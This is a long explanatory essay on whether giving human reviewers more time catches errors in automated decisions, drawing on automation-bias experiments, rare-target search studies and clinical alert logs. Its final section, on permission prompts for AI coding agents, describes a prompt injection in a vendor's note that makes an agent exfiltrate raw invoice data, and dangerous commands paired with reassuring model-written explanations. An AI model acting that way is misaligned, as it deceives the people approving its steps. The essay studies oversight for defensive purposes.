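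Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the task, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for a type of DNA test. Wrong AI advice turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in both cases.

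The countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. In the 19 misled assessments made under the countdown, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points in those made without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could be due to chance. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be converted into a catch rate. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, not from a time limit on each one.

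People sometimes take longer without a change in deadline, and they don't necessarily catch more errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes deliberated for longer but tended to follow the AI more when it was wrong. The formula for the best review time gives a longer review when more is at stake, but it assumes the extra time is used for checking. These participants may have used it to worry about the decision or look for reasons to trust the AI's advice.

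Motivation may matter as much as time. Shimabukuro (2026), in a second-hand account written with an AI's help, describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which faulty AI advice lowered accuracy with or without a 30-second countdown. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each answer raised the rate at which they overrode faulty advice from 20% to 42%. If the account is accurate, people still didn't override most of the faulty advice.

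### Cases differ in the time they need

A single catch-rate curve for all errors can hide large differences between them. Suppose half of the bank's 50 wrong proposals have obvious errors, with a τ of 3 seconds, and the other half have buried ones, with a τ of 120 seconds. Clerks who spend 20 seconds on each case will catch about 22 of the 25 obvious errors but only 2 of the 25 buried ones. The overall catch rate will be 47%, but customers with problems like the parental-leave case will get almost no protection. At 190 seconds per case, the clerks would catch 17 or 18 of the buried errors and hardly any more of the obvious ones.

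In content moderation, the time people take can vary a lot within one narrow task. In Davidson (2026), *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. The median decision took 11.4 seconds. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer, presumably because they could not choose by the most offensive word and had to weigh the topic, the author and the replies. Pairs with no slurs took 69% longer than pairs in which only one post contained a racist slur.

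Decision times depended more on the person deciding than on the pair of posts. Together, who was deciding, how many pairs they had already seen and whether the slurs matched accounted for about 47% of the variation in decision times (measured on a logarithmic scale). After adjustment for the person and the order of the pairs, all the features that Davidson had varied in the posts explained only 6.6% of the remaining variation. People also became much faster as they went on, averaging 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 on the last. Davidson attributes this to learning, but some of it could be declining care, and there is no way to separate the two in the data because these choices have no right answers. For the same reason, the figures show how long people took, not how long they needed, and people may have stopped too soon even on the harder pairs, where they took 31% longer.

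If the time needed varies this much, reviewers should spend extra time where it catches the most errors, which requires a way to recognise slow cases in advance. Davidson also gave the pairs to six AI models that write out their reasoning before answering. When he grouped the pairs by the slurs they contained, the average length of each model's reasoning correlated strongly with the average time people took (0.85 to 0.93). For individual decisions, the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.19. A platform could therefore use reasoning length to decide which kinds of posts deserve longer reviews, but reasoning length would be a poor basis for setting the time for a particular post.

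## Automation bias and whether more time reduces it

Longer reviews catch more errors only if reviewers spend the extra time checking. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system instead of checking other evidence, may keep them from doing so. In several experiments, people who had a machine's help missed errors that people without it caught in the same amount of time.

Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to report it, as when a clerk doesn't open a forged payslip because the software passed the application without a warning. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a clerk confirms the wrong rejection of a parent on leave.

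### The flight-simulation experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both types in the 1990s with a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

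The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations, and 23% of the students followed all six.

The omission errors were not due to a lack of time. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds if nobody responded, and students without the aid caught 97% of the six events while doing the same joystick task. Students with the aid underestimated it on average, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both types.

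In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. Working in pairs did not reduce either type of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation. Students who learned about the two types of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

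People might follow a wrong automated recommendation because they don't check other information, or because they check it but trust the machine more. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students knew how reliable each source was. Over 18 versions of the problem, they favoured neither source on average and generally chose the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong recommendations (commission errors) mainly because they fail to check other sources.

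This is limited evidence, because the students had both readings in front of them, had nothing else to do and were not putting a real engine at risk. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite later experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed to tell that the machine was wrong and still followed it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Each explanation is therefore probably right for some people.

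### Complacency, anchoring and justified trust

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010 and argued that how people direct their attention contributes to both. In their account, complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and it affects experts as well as novices. A reviewer who is complacent for this reason might check more if she had fewer other tasks, even with the same time per case.

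Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is a more general tendency to stay too close to the first answer a person sees. It doesn't require trust in machines. One explanation is that moving away from the first answer takes effort, so people stop once they reach something plausible. If that is right, more time should reduce anchoring.

*Deciding Fast and Slow*, the study in which students' results appeared on screen for 10 to 25 seconds, includes a formula that helps to separate these problems. Applied to the bank, it gives the odds, in the clerk's mind, that a proposal is wrong:

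odds = E^α × M^β × B^γ

E is how strongly the evidence the clerk has read favours "wrong" over "correct", M is the same ratio for the machine's proposal, and B is her belief before seeing either. For an unbiased clerk, all three exponents equal 1. If she anchors on the machine's answer, β is greater than 1 and she gives the proposal too much weight.

Suppose the clerk starts neutral (B = 1) and the software is right four times out of five, whichever answer is correct, so M is 1/4. The employer's note multiplies the odds that the proposal is wrong by eight. For an unbiased clerk, the odds are then 8 × 1/4, or 2 to 1 that the proposal is wrong, so she stops it. If β is 2, the odds are 8 × (1/4)², or 1 to 2, so she confirms the rejection even though she has read the note.

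A clerk who never opens the note has E = 1, so her odds are 1 to 4 and she also confirms. She has correctly weighed what she read, and her trust in the software matches its record. A third clerk reads the note but believes the software is right 95% of the time. This makes her odds 8 to 19, and she confirms because she is misinformed about the software's accuracy.

The bank's records would show the same click for all three clerks. More time might help the first clerk reconsider, but it would help the second only if she opened the note, and the third needs better information about the software. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to respond with training or new procedures that don't address every cause.

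Trusting a machine without checking it can also be sensible. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid helped overall, although students who had it could have done better by also glancing at the gauges. A clearer test of bias compares people who are given the machine's wrong answers with people who judge the same cases without the machine.

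### The e-prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues made this comparison with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. For each patient, the students received a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which would harm that patient. They could look up any medicine in a standard reference built into the system.

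The software gave no alerts in three scenarios and correctly warned about the harmful medicine in another three. In the remaining three, it gave no warning about the harmful medicine but raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check with the reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
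|---|---|---|---|
| **Students missed the harmful medicine** | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| **Students withheld a safe medicine they were watching for in the analysis** | 7% | 5% | 64% |
| **All prescribing errors** | 320 | 132 | 597 |

The second row covers one safe medicine in each scenario, which the incorrect alerts falsely flagged. Correct alerts cut total errors by 59%, and incorrect ones raised them by 87%. The totals include errors unrelated to the alerts, such as copying a dose wrongly.

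If every error counts equally, alerts like these would do more good than harm if they were right in more than about 60% of scenarios. This threshold assumes students would behave the same way however accurate the alerts were. Lyell and colleagues warn that people rely more on highly accurate automation, so they are less likely to notice when it fails.

The researchers also varied the complexity of the task. Simple scenarios had six pieces of information and three medicines, while complex ones had 17 and eight. When the alerts were incorrect, students missed the harmful medicine in 79% of the simple scenarios and 75% of the complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third set of scenarios, the system interrupted students while they were reading about a medicine and made them calculate a dose. The interruptions did not significantly change either type of error.

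Lyell and colleagues did not find that complexity or interruptions made automation bias worse, which is weak evidence that the bias is not mainly a response to having too much to do. The complex scenarios may not have been much harder, since without alerts students missed the harmful medicine about as often in simple scenarios (46%) as in complex ones (48%). Interrupted students had plenty of time to resume, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. The study did not vary the time available.

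The interruptions appeared only when a student was viewing drug information, so they give some indication of what students checked. In the scenario with incorrect alerts, 116 of the 120 students triggered one, compared with 84 in the scenario without alerts. Nearly all of them therefore opened the reference when the alerts were incorrect, yet 79% of the 116 missed the harmful medicine and about 60% withheld the safe one. The alert linked directly to the entry for the medicine it named, which may have drawn attention away from the other entries. Students who opened the right entry may also have failed to see that it contradicted the alert.

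### Advice from language models

Qualified doctors trained in AI can also be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions.

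Patel, who writes a medical newsletter, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the group that received the errors and 84.9% in the other group. This raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the trial's reported difference is 14, presumably after statistical adjustment. If all of the raw difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy in those cases was about 23 points lower in the group that received the errors.

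The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Skitka's experiments and the prescribing experiment can separate the two because some participants worked without help. The trial does show that the AI's errors still misled doctors who had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore its advice.

Explanations give reviewers more to read but may not help them find mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw its written reasons. Recommendations raised agreement with the AI by 19 percentage points, and written reasons raised it by about five more. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the reasons led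 evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

These agreement figures don't measure bias by themselves, but the reasons came from the same system as the recommendation. So a clerk who spends an extra minute reading the software's explanation of a rejection gets no independent evidence.

### Giving reviewers more time

In the first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, people rejected more of the AI's planted errors when they had more time. In the second, the researchers tested saving the extra time for cases where the AI was unsure. They reasoned that moving away from the AI's answer helps when that answer is probably wrong and hurts when it is probably right. If so, the best policy is to spend as little time as possible on confident predictions and the remaining time on uncertain ones.

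The 479 participants again predicted whether students would pass a class, and they saw three facts about each student that the AI lacked. One group had 25 seconds for each case the AI was unsure about and 10 seconds for the rest. A second group had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. A third had about 18 seconds for every case, a fourth had either 10 or 25 seconds, assigned at random, and a fifth had 25 seconds for every case but no AI.

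When the AI was both unsure and wrong, people working without it got 62% of cases right in 25 seconds. People who saw the AI's prediction got only 38% right in the same time, barely more than the 36% they got right in 18 seconds. Those who had 25 seconds and saw the AI's confidence got 44% right.

Seeing the AI's answer therefore lowered people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and giving them seven more seconds raised it by only about one. The first experiment suggested a gain of about seven points from seven more seconds, but its margin of error ran from less than one point to nearly 13, so the two results are compatible. The confidence label seems to have helped more than the extra time, but everyone who saw the label also got the extra time, so the label's separate effect is unknown.

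The time policy did not improve overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in all five groups. People who had longer for uncertain cases, but didn't know why, agreed with 84% of the AI's confident predictions, compared with 88% among people who had 18 seconds for every case. The researchers suspect that the long reviews of weak predictions made people distrust the AI in general. The policy gives the least time to errors that the AI makes confidently. People working without AI got only 30% of those cases right, so longer reviews might not have caught many of the errors.

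### The video-ad reviews

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, November 2026) compares reviewers who saw a machine's findings on screen, and took longer, with reviewers who worked without them. Staff at an advertising technology company checked AI-generated product videos for mistakes such as a garbled label or an extra suitcase wheel. Other AI models, called judges, had already flagged possible problems. Reviewers who saw these findings had to accept or reject each one and could add problems the judges had missed.

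On 60 ads, reviews took a median of 4.1 minutes with the findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without. Reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two people who later reviewed the same ads without the findings marked 26%. One person did both, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

The extra 1.2 minutes do not seem to explain the difference. When Agarwaal and colleagues looked only at reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes and had no findings, reviewers still marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% on the same ads with findings. That gap was hardly smaller than before, although the researchers didn't assign the longer reviews at random, and reviewers may have spent longer on difficult ads.

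It is less clear which reviewers were right. Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products. People labelled a separate set of 120 scenes without seeing the judge's output, and only 26 of the judge's 56 flags on those scenes were correct, a precision of 46%. If its precision was the same on the reviewed ads, reviewers wrongly accepted at least 29 of every 100 findings.

But the reviewed ads probably contained more defects than the separate set. In the separate set, the judge flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 sound ones. In the reviewed ads, it flagged 70% of all scenes. If its error rates were the same there, about 65% of the scenes in the reviewed ads were defective and about 84% of its flags were correct. Accepting 75% of its findings would then not suggest excessive trust, and the people who worked without findings would have missed most of the defects. Agarwaal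 and colleagues say they cannot tell how many of the additional marks were right, because nobody labelled the reviewed ads independently.

Reviewers rejected 153 of the machines' 187 findings about mispronounced words, perhaps because replaying one line of narration is a quick and independent check. Comparing a moving product with its catalogue photographs takes more work. Reviewers accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on products but only 61% of those about shape, colour or markings.

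The reviewer who saw the ads both ways also sped up when working without findings. Median review time fell from 4.4 minutes over the first 20 ads to 1.5 over the last 20, and the share of scenes marked fell from 25% to 12%. With findings, the share was about the same at the start (61%) and end (59%), which could mean either steadier attention or steady agreement with the judge.

### Which part is a shortage of time

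More time helps most when reviewers can already see the evidence, know enough to disagree and are still working through the case. The student experiment with planted errors and the alien prescription task both met these conditions. The part of automation bias that more time reduces resembles anchoring. Patriot missile crews may face it in an extreme form, since they can have only seconds to question the system's output.

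Much of the bias appears even when people have enough time. Skitka's students needed only to glance at a gauge, and the people who judged uncertain cases without AI did much better in the same 25 seconds. Some people in these experiments probably never looked for other evidence, and others looked but gave it too little weight. A longer deadline doesn't make either group check properly. Changing what reviewers see, or asking them to judge a case before they see the proposal, might reduce the bias more.

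A bank could find out which problem it has by giving two groups of clerks the same seeded errors and two minutes per case, but showing only the second group the software's proposals. If the first group catches 60% of the errors and the second catches 35%, two minutes is enough to catch many of the errors that the second group misses. The bank could then give the second group four minutes. If its catch rate rises to 55%, a shortage of time explains most of the gap. If it rises only to 38%, the bank would be paying for twice the review time while the clerks still missed most of the errors.

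## Clinical alerts, repetition and rare errors

Reviewers often stop checking well before their time runs out. When a doctor's order triggers a pop-up alert, hospital software can log how long the alert stays open, and more than a million of these times have been recorded. Most alerts are closed within seconds, even though they stay on the screen until the doctor responds. Because the alerts concern the doctor's own decisions, the logs can't show how often people approving automated decisions catch errors, but they can show how long people look at messages that appear repeatedly and seldom matter.

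Psychologists have described three processes that can weaken a check even when the reviewer has plenty of time. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during a long watch. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

### Habituation and the vigilance decrement

A bank clerk may barely notice the thousandth red mark, even if it is as likely to be wrong as the first. In the same way, people who move next to a railway soon stop noticing the trains, without deciding to ignore them.

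Duke University's health system in North Carolina introduced an alert that appeared when a patient's blood pressure was uncontrolled. Clinicians had to acknowledge the reading and choose or type a response. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, found that the median time on the alert was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there.

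Practice could also explain the fall in response time, because a clinician who knows the menu of reasons can pick the right one faster without thinking any less about the patient. A hospital could distinguish practice from habituation by occasionally changing the alert's content, since only clinicians who still read the alert would notice.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect signals as they spend longer on a task. In an experiment the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of them within the first half-hour. But as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. Mackworth's result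 therefore applies best to a person with a veto over a fast process, who loses the chance to intervene if her attention lapses. A clerk under a consent rule can look at the file again, although she may become less willing to do so as the day goes on.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered displays for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the same effect in searches of mammograms, skin lesions and road scenes.

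The first task was artificial, so the researchers repeated it with virtual luggage assembled from real X-ray images. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, a conference abstract, describes people searching bags of 3 to 18 objects for guns and knives. They missed 18% of the weapons when half the bags contained one and 40% when 1% of the bags did.

People seem to miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. When nearly every bag being screened is harmless, "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, and people learn to give it faster. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies showing that people look at fewer objects in each bag when targets are rare. They are also more likely to look straight at a rare target and dismiss it.

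Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong proposals from correct ones (her sensitivity, *d′*) from how suspicious a proposal must look before she stops it (her criterion, *c*). In the standard version of the theory:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of correct proposals stopped = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become much more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The average increase in reluctance is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger increases, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. The increase was also larger when people learned after every trial whether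 they had been right, and few reviewers get that feedback at work.

This reluctance can be reasonable. Suppose a clerk has a *d′* of 2 and reviews 1,000 proposed rejections, of which 50 are wrong. With a neutral criterion (*c* = 0), she catches 84% of the wrong rejections but also stops 16% of the correct ones, which makes 159 mistakes in all. If *p* is the error rate of the system, the criterion that minimises the total number of mistakes is:

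c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

At an error rate of 5%, that gives a criterion of about 1.47. With it, she makes only 40 mistakes, but her catch rate drops to 32%. But if a wrong rejection does 19 times as much harm as a false refusal, the neutral criterion is best. So a clerk who has learned that the software is usually right may be minimising the number of mistakes, although the bank wants her to minimise harm.

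Extra time doesn't change how rare the errors are or how much harm they do, but it could still help a great deal if the clerk used it to find new evidence. If her *d′* rose from 2 to 3, she would catch 70% of the errors instead of 32%, using the criterion that gives the fewest mistakes in each case.

A particular error can also be much rarer than a system's overall error rate suggests. In a game about airport screening, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A bank's software might be wrong in 5% of cases but make the parental-leave mistake in only one case in a thousand. Clerks could then be good at catching the common errors and still miss most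 of the parental-leave mistakes.

Improving the software may weaken the review for the same reason. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the clerks' catch rate falls from 60% to 40% because they now expect fewer errors. Out of 1,000 customers, 6 rather than 20 are wrongly rejected, so customers are better off. But the clerks now catch only 4 errors, compared with 30 before, for the same hours of work. (The fall to 40% is a guess, since most experiments compare rare targets with targets that appear half the time.)

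### Slowing people down

People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, so the luggage experiments tested whether slowing them down would help. A warning, called a "speeding ticket", appeared when someone answered "nothing here" too quickly. The warnings slowed these answers by about 0.7 seconds, but people went on missing the weapons.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection. In that one, people did short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

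Later attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including an eye-tracker that showed people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at. In their own experiment, Becker and colleagues scattered extra displays with known targets among the real ones and told people afterwards where each target was. People found more of the real targets, and took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 to decide that a display had none. In a further experiment that tracked eye movements, people given the extra displays didn't inspect more items, but their eyes went more readily to items that resembled the known targets. The improvement therefore probably comes more from better guidance than from longer searching.

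Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that a little more time fixes one kind of miss. Participants often knew a target was present but had already pressed the wrong key, and they caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching luggage images still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. An undo button would therefore help a clerk who notices a problem just as she clicks "confirm", but not one who never notices it.

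More time also does little for a reviewer who is thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. When their minds had wandered, they were less accurate and took longer to decide that no target was present. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

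This conclusion is tentative because the researchers controlled how rare the targets were but not when people's minds wandered. Still, the time used is hard to interpret, because people miss more targets both when they expect to find nothing and answer faster, and when they daydream and answer more slowly.

### How long clinicians look at alerts

Elias and colleagues analysed 1,226,644 pop-up alerts that 3,796 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at Duke saw over 17 months. They measured dwell time, the number of seconds each alert stayed open. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds.

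| Median seconds per alert | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing data, such as the patient's weight** | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| **Billing and documentation** | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| **Forgotten action** | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| **Patient safety** | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| **Any alert accepted with a click** | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| **Any alert that required typing or a menu choice** | 7.1 | 6.0 |

Clinicians spent about twice as long on safety alerts as on the others, which suggests that they weren't closing everything by reflex. But any one safety alert would also have been unfamiliar, because safety alerts made up 59 of the 75 kinds of alert but only about 4% of the alerts that appeared. They were also more likely to require typing. The extra seconds on alerts that needed more than one click may have gone into typing and choosing, and the researchers couldn't tell whether spending longer on an alert led to better care.

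The Duke figures leave out drug-interaction alerts because the system couldn't time them accurately. McDaniel and colleagues analysed 25,965 such alerts in 2016 and found a median dwell time of 8 seconds. The ten most frequent alerts had shorter dwell times than alerts that appeared only once, which we would expect from either habituation or practice.

Some medication alerts take much longer than eight seconds to handle. *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts* describes a pharmacist working through alerts about hospital patients with overlapping opioid orders. An alert took about 5 minutes on average when the orders needed no change and 21 minutes when the pharmacist had to contact a doctor or nurse. These times include fixing the problem and writing it up. A doctor who already knows the patient might reach the same judgment much faster, but would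 probably need more than a few seconds if she had to look at the other orders.

### What quick responses and overrides can't show

A clinician who closes an alert quickly may still have read it. One common alert at Duke, a notice that the patient's eyes were dilated with a request to offer sunglasses, takes about two seconds to read. Elias and colleagues suspect that clinicians closed many alerts in under two seconds out of habit, but could not rule out that the clinicians had understood the message and chosen a response.

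Clinicians may also check the patient's record after they close the alert. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did after opening 616 alerts that did not interrupt their work. They went straight to the patient's record after 34% of all alerts and 55% of those that recommended a medication. A timer on the alert alone would have missed this work. Similarly, if a clerk closed the software's summary after four seconds and then spent six minutes in the customer's file, a timer on the summary would miss those six minutes.

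Override rates are just as ambiguous. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors in a Korean emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 medication alerts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) cite studies in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts. A member of the team that runs the alerts at their Boston hospital told them that an alert is doing really well if clinicians accept it 20% of the time.

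Many of these overrides are correct. A clinician in Boston explained that opioids cause itching, which staff had long ago recorded as an allergy in some patients' files. The allergy alert therefore appears whenever someone orders an opioid for one of these patients, and dismissing it is correct. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor had already dealt with the risk or the alert wasn't relevant.

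An override rate, like an agreement rate, therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer's decisions were right. Of 1,100 such alerts, 100 would deserve action. A doctor who overrides 1,000 may have acted on all 100 of those, or on only about nine if the doctor chose at random.

Someone has to judge individual overrides to find out whether they were appropriate. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* cites research in which up to 84% of overrides were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues, who studied prescribing for American outpatients in 2014, judged an average of 53% appropriate. Even an inappropriate override doesn't always harm the patient, because many interactions cause a problem only occasionally.

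### Alert fatigue

Hospitals usually call the underlying problem alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review by Ray, Wilson and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, describes it as a state in which too many or irrelevant alerts lead people to engage with alerts less than good care requires. The researchers looked for a way to measure it in 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined a measure, the number of alerts, which assumes that more alerts cause more fatigue. Only three reported how many alert overrides were appropriate.

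Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a large, lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier period, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet tested this measure. The published evidence on Duke's blood pressure alert would not meet the definition, because clinicians came to spend less time on the alert but may have responded as well as before.

Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued isn't enough to show whether alerts are working. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

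Ray and colleagues suggest another sign that doctors have become numb to alerts in general, which is that they override different kinds at similar rates. The Korean data fit this only partly. Alerts about dose, age and pregnancy made up 91% of the total, and doctors overrode between 60% and 65% of each kind, but only 52% of allergy alerts. They also overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients, compared with 69% for the least ill. These alerts appeared as messages within the order form, so doctors may not have noticed some of them.

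Studies of patient monitors that nurses respond to give more direct evidence of alert fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects. Several of the studies linked frequent false alarms to slower or weaker responses. Alert fatigue is therefore probably real, but the usual evidence, high numbers of alerts and overrides, doesn't show how common it is or how much harm it does.

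Alerts are also unlikely to cause fatigue just by taking up time. The median clinician at Duke spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts and 28 seconds on outpatient ones. Elias and colleagues conclude that the interruptions are a more likely cause than the time spent. A doctor who loses her place in an order may need far longer to recover it than she spent on the alert, and that time isn't included in the logs.

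The total is low partly because clinicians close alerts so fast, which is the behaviour it is meant to explain. But most clinicians would still have time for longer reviews. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month, which would take six minutes at 30 seconds each. The busiest 5% saw an average of 169 and would need about 85 minutes. Drug-interaction alerts would add to both figures.

The busiest clinicians saw almost eight times as many alerts as their colleagues but spent about as long on each one, an average of 4.7 seconds compared with about 4.9. These averages include a few alerts that stayed open for minutes, so typical response times could still differ. Even so, if seeing more alerts made people dismiss them faster, the busiest clinicians should have been noticeably faster.

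## Permission prompts from AI agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on the user's computer. A developer types a task, such as "fix the login bug", and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task is finished. Many agents stop before risky steps and ask for approval. Because the developer is deciding whether to approve an automated action, these responses bear more directly on how much review time makes approval meaningful than responses to clinical alerts do.

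### What the prompt shows

The language model proposes each step, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out. The harness can first show the developer a prompt. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for the coding agent Claude Code describes a Manual mode that prompts before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The developer can approve the step, refuse it or, for many commands, approve it and stop further prompts of the same kind.

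These prompts follow a consent rule, usually without a deadline. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses it tested wait indefinitely for an answer. The time available therefore rarely limits the review, although developers may be in a hurry for other reasons.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. The permission prompt showed a dense line of shell code to check whether the file existed, replace the word and then search the file for both the old and new words. A developer who knows the shell well can work out from the prompt alone what this line does.

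Other prompts leave out what the developer needs to know. The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the script contains, so the developer has to open the script to judge it. The two-word command `cargo build` compiles a program along with code that other people wrote. If some of that code is malicious, it could read the developer's login keys during the build, and finding it might take hours.

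Sometimes the problem lies in a step before the one the user is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, and the user would have to trace how the agent made the file to see what is wrong.

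The agent's description of a step is not independent evidence. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation that the model wrote.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

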